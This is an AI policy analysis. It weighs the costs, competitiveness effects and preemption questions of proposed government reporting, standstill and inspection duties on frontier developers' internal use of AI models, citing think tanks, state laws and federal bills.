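Companies can also face delays that no statute requires. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A company that dislikes a fixed 30-day wait might still prefer it to an improvised delay with no stated end.

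### Would rivals gain?

The competitiveness argument has had powerful supporters. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, repeatedly warned that a patchwork of state rules would put the United States behind adversaries such as China. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that bills in California and New York impose costs far beyond those states, and that these costs far outweigh the local benefits.

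How much a rival gains depends on the duty imposed. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American company whose 1,000 researchers work a total of about two million hours a year. If those researchers spend 1,000 hours on reports, the company loses 0.05% of its research time, delaying its work by about four hours a year. On the figures above, standstills would delay it by 11 to 60 days a year, and a 60-day delay could let the Chinese developer close a third of the gap in one year. Competition with China is therefore a serious argument against a standstill that only one country adopts, but a very weak one against a reporting requirement, unless the reports leak.

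Giving regulators better information could also protect an American lead. A rival that stole an internal model would catch up immediately, and a report that exposed poor security might prevent the theft. The Commerce Department presented its 2024 rule partly as a way to keep the defence industry competitive, because officials needed to know what companies were building to decide whether to stimulate further development.

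*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre, distinguishes the use of AI within a country from its development at the global frontier. Koonin considers regulation of use broadly feasible, but sees structural limits on traditional regulation of frontier development. Internal deployment falls into both categories. American law cannot control how fast Chinese companies automate their research, but American officials do not need China's cooperation to ask a company in San Francisco what its AI agents are doing.

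Thresholds that exempt smaller American companies help them a little. However, Nolan reports that some smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed under the White House's voluntary framework. Models with openly available weights, including those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, appear to fall outside the framework. The same concern applies to any measure that produces something like a seal of approval. A favourable finding from a licensed verifier might influence customers in this way, but a confidential report on internal use should not, because it gives the company nothing to advertise.

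### Moving abroad or staying internal

A company could try to avoid a duty by moving its research. This would have been difficult under the 2024 rule, which covered American companies' foreign branches as well as anyone located in the United States. A developer would have had to reorganise as a foreign company and move its staff and computing clusters, which is far more work than the few hundred hours of paperwork it would have avoided. A long standstill or a licence requirement would give it a stronger reason to move. State laws are easier to avoid. RAISE, for example, applies only to models with a connection to New York.

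A company can avoid rules on released models much more easily by keeping a model internal than by moving abroad. If only release requires a public report and a federal review, the company can use an unreleased model for its own research without either. Most companies will still release most models, because customers bring in far more money than a report costs. But some models may be worth more to their developer for research than as products, and exempting internal use gives the developer another reason to keep those models secret.

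The gaps that Kwon and Casper identify could distort competition as well as weaken oversight, because a developer that released its models would have duties that a rival could avoid by keeping its models internal. Extending the rules to internal use would reduce the rival's advantage, so competitiveness can also be a reason to give regulators this information.

### Who supports which duties

Many people in this debate support transparency or audits but might not accept duties on internal use. TechNet, a trade association, joined the 2025 letter against SB 53, but in April 2026 it told Bloomberg Government that its members supported federal transparency rules (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). The article was about the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill that would make companies disclose how they train their largest models. A company could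 probably tell the public a great deal about its training without describing what its internal agents do.

Others interviewed for the same article had doubts about the bill. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, said companies might distrust rules written by the Federal Trade Commission because of criticism that the agency had become political. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill would mainly create new ways to sue developers.

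The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, has published more than one view. *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's October 2026 report for AEI on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument for reports, including reports on internal use, but it gives little support to a standstill. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* likewise prefers SB 53 to the vetoed SB 1047.

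AEI's Bronwyn Howell is more sceptical of regulating developers. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), she tells AI leaders to look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. In December, she argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. This is sensible for hospitals and banks, which already have regulators. But with internal deployment, the industry using the model is AI development itself, so there is no other regulator to manage the risk.

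Some objections to the strongest proposals concern provisions other than the information requirements. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) argues that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would discourage people from advancing the frontier because the Energy Department could nationalise a successful company's technology. The bill itself only asks the department to propose options to Congress, which could include nationalisation. Congress could remove that clause and keep the demands for documents.

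The Trump administration opposes most state rules and has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Its actions in June suggest that it objects less to federal intervention than to state laws. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body would concentrate too much power, but that leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work after Mythos. He wants private bodies to verify developers' safety claims.

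OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology examined provision by provision. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Sam Altman has also praised a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-run regulator like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. These positions show that OpenAI accepts some federal oversight, but do not commit it to a standstill or to inspectors watching its agents. Anthropic has offered more specific support. It backed SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use and has drafted a federal bill that provides for outside evaluators.

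*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. It predicts that rigorous audits will make investors and customers more confident, which would offset some of the cost of the audits.

### Five tests for a low-regret measure

IFP takes the objections about cost and competitiveness seriously and still recommends some new duties. It is unsure how dangerous automated research will become, so it looks for measures that governments would not regret if the danger proved small. Fist and colleagues give five criteria. A measure should:

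1. target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

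All the information powers do fairly well on the second criterion if they apply only to internal use, because customers can keep using existing products. The table rates the powers on the other four criteria. It lists prior notice and a standstill separately because they perform so differently.

| Power | Targets serious harm | Worth having if the risk is small | Fair to the cautious | Hard to misuse |
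|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reports | Yes, if limited to grave risks | Yes | Mostly, though a frank company invites more questions | Mostly |
| Prior notice alone | Depends on the trigger | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though officials could apply informal pressure |
| Prior notice with a standstill | Depends on the trigger | Doubtful | No, if one country acts alone | Only with a fixed length and limited extensions |
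| Incident reports | Yes, if limited to serious events | Yes | Doubtful, because careful monitoring finds more incidents | Mostly |
| Demands for documents and access | Depends on the statute | Yes, if officials use them sparingly | Yes | Only with a right to object |
| On-site inspection | Depends on the statute | Probably, for its security benefits | Mostly | Depends on who chooses the inspectors |

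Two of the cheapest powers have a weakness under the fourth criterion. Companies that monitor carefully and report candidly give officials more bad news. If officials respond by investigating those companies first, every developer will learn to look less hard for problems.

The main concern about powers to withhold approval or restrict a model is that the government could misuse them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that a condition of approval meant to guard against cyberweapons could become a demand to explain why a model disagrees with federal policy. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants disclosure, judicial review and possibly congressional overrides for any attempt to restrict a model. Because both groups are mainly worried about these powers, they have less reason to oppose a report with fixed questions. Private verification has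 a different risk, which is that a few firms will become too close to the developers that hire them. To reduce it, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk in the final phase of ARI's plan.

IFP's recommendations are close to these results, since they combine legal duties on risk management and incident reporting with voluntary disclosure of figures on automated research. IFP thinks the commercial and geopolitical risks of publishing such figures are manageable because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry's general technical trends, but it would keep some breakthroughs out of public view. It also wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier developers, where they could learn about internal deployments, though it does not propose a legal right of entry. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic with a large stake in its success,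 writes in *Import AI 468* that the recommendations would give governments more options as powerful systems develop, which suggests he doesn't see them as ruinous for developers.

### One federal rule or several state rules?

A company that operates nationally may owe similar reports to several states. The economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026). He compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where boats had to pay one toll after another.

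Reporting to several states would add little cost. If a company spent 333 hours on its first state's reports and a tenth as long adapting them for each additional state, California, New York and Illinois together would take about 400 hours. All fifty states would take just under 2,000 hours, or about $390,000 at $200 an hour, which is less than 0.1% of $500 million. McLaughlin's comparison to tolls fits standstills much better than reports, because fifty standstills with different triggers and starting dates could hold up research for months.

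The current patchwork of state AI laws is much smaller than the number of bills suggests. Commonplace cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, which counted 276 state laws on AI from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. But even similar laws can set different deadlines. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a commentary in favour of a national standard by the pseudonymous lockestep1776, points out that a developer covered by both California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour one has to meet the shorter. One state's law can therefore determine the deadline for a company based in another. The additional expense is modest, though, because the two states use the same categories of incident and the company can send both the same report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries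 disagree over key definitions and scope, which would be harder to reconcile than deadlines.

All three state laws let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication by passing such a standard, without overriding (preempting) state law.

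Preemption has been the more contentious route. Two attempts failed in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the first, and backers of the second withdrew it from the annual defence bill after strong public opposition, according to Commonplace. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, would have overridden certain state laws on AI development for three years. That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including 98 Republicans, signed a letter against the leading preemption draft, according to lockestep1776.

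Supporters of preemption say that a federal rule that leaves state laws in place only adds another layer of regulation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, argues that a federal statute must replace the patchwork of state laws. ARI would allow preemption only if the federal law met minimum conditions, and then only for the functions Congress had taken over.

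For internal deployment, replacing state laws with a federal one matters mainly because the federal law might collect less information. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would come close to matching the state laws' reporting requirements. IFP notes that the bill requires developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, much like California's, and to say whether a critical safety incident involved such use. A federal law that overrode the state laws but required only public reports on released models would leave regulators knowing less about internal use than they do now.

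Even if the federal duties were as strong as the state duties they replaced, reporting could lapse during the transition. If preemption began when the president signed the law and the Commerce Department then took 180 days to write its reporting rules, developers could skip two quarterly summaries. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the first equivalent federal report was due.
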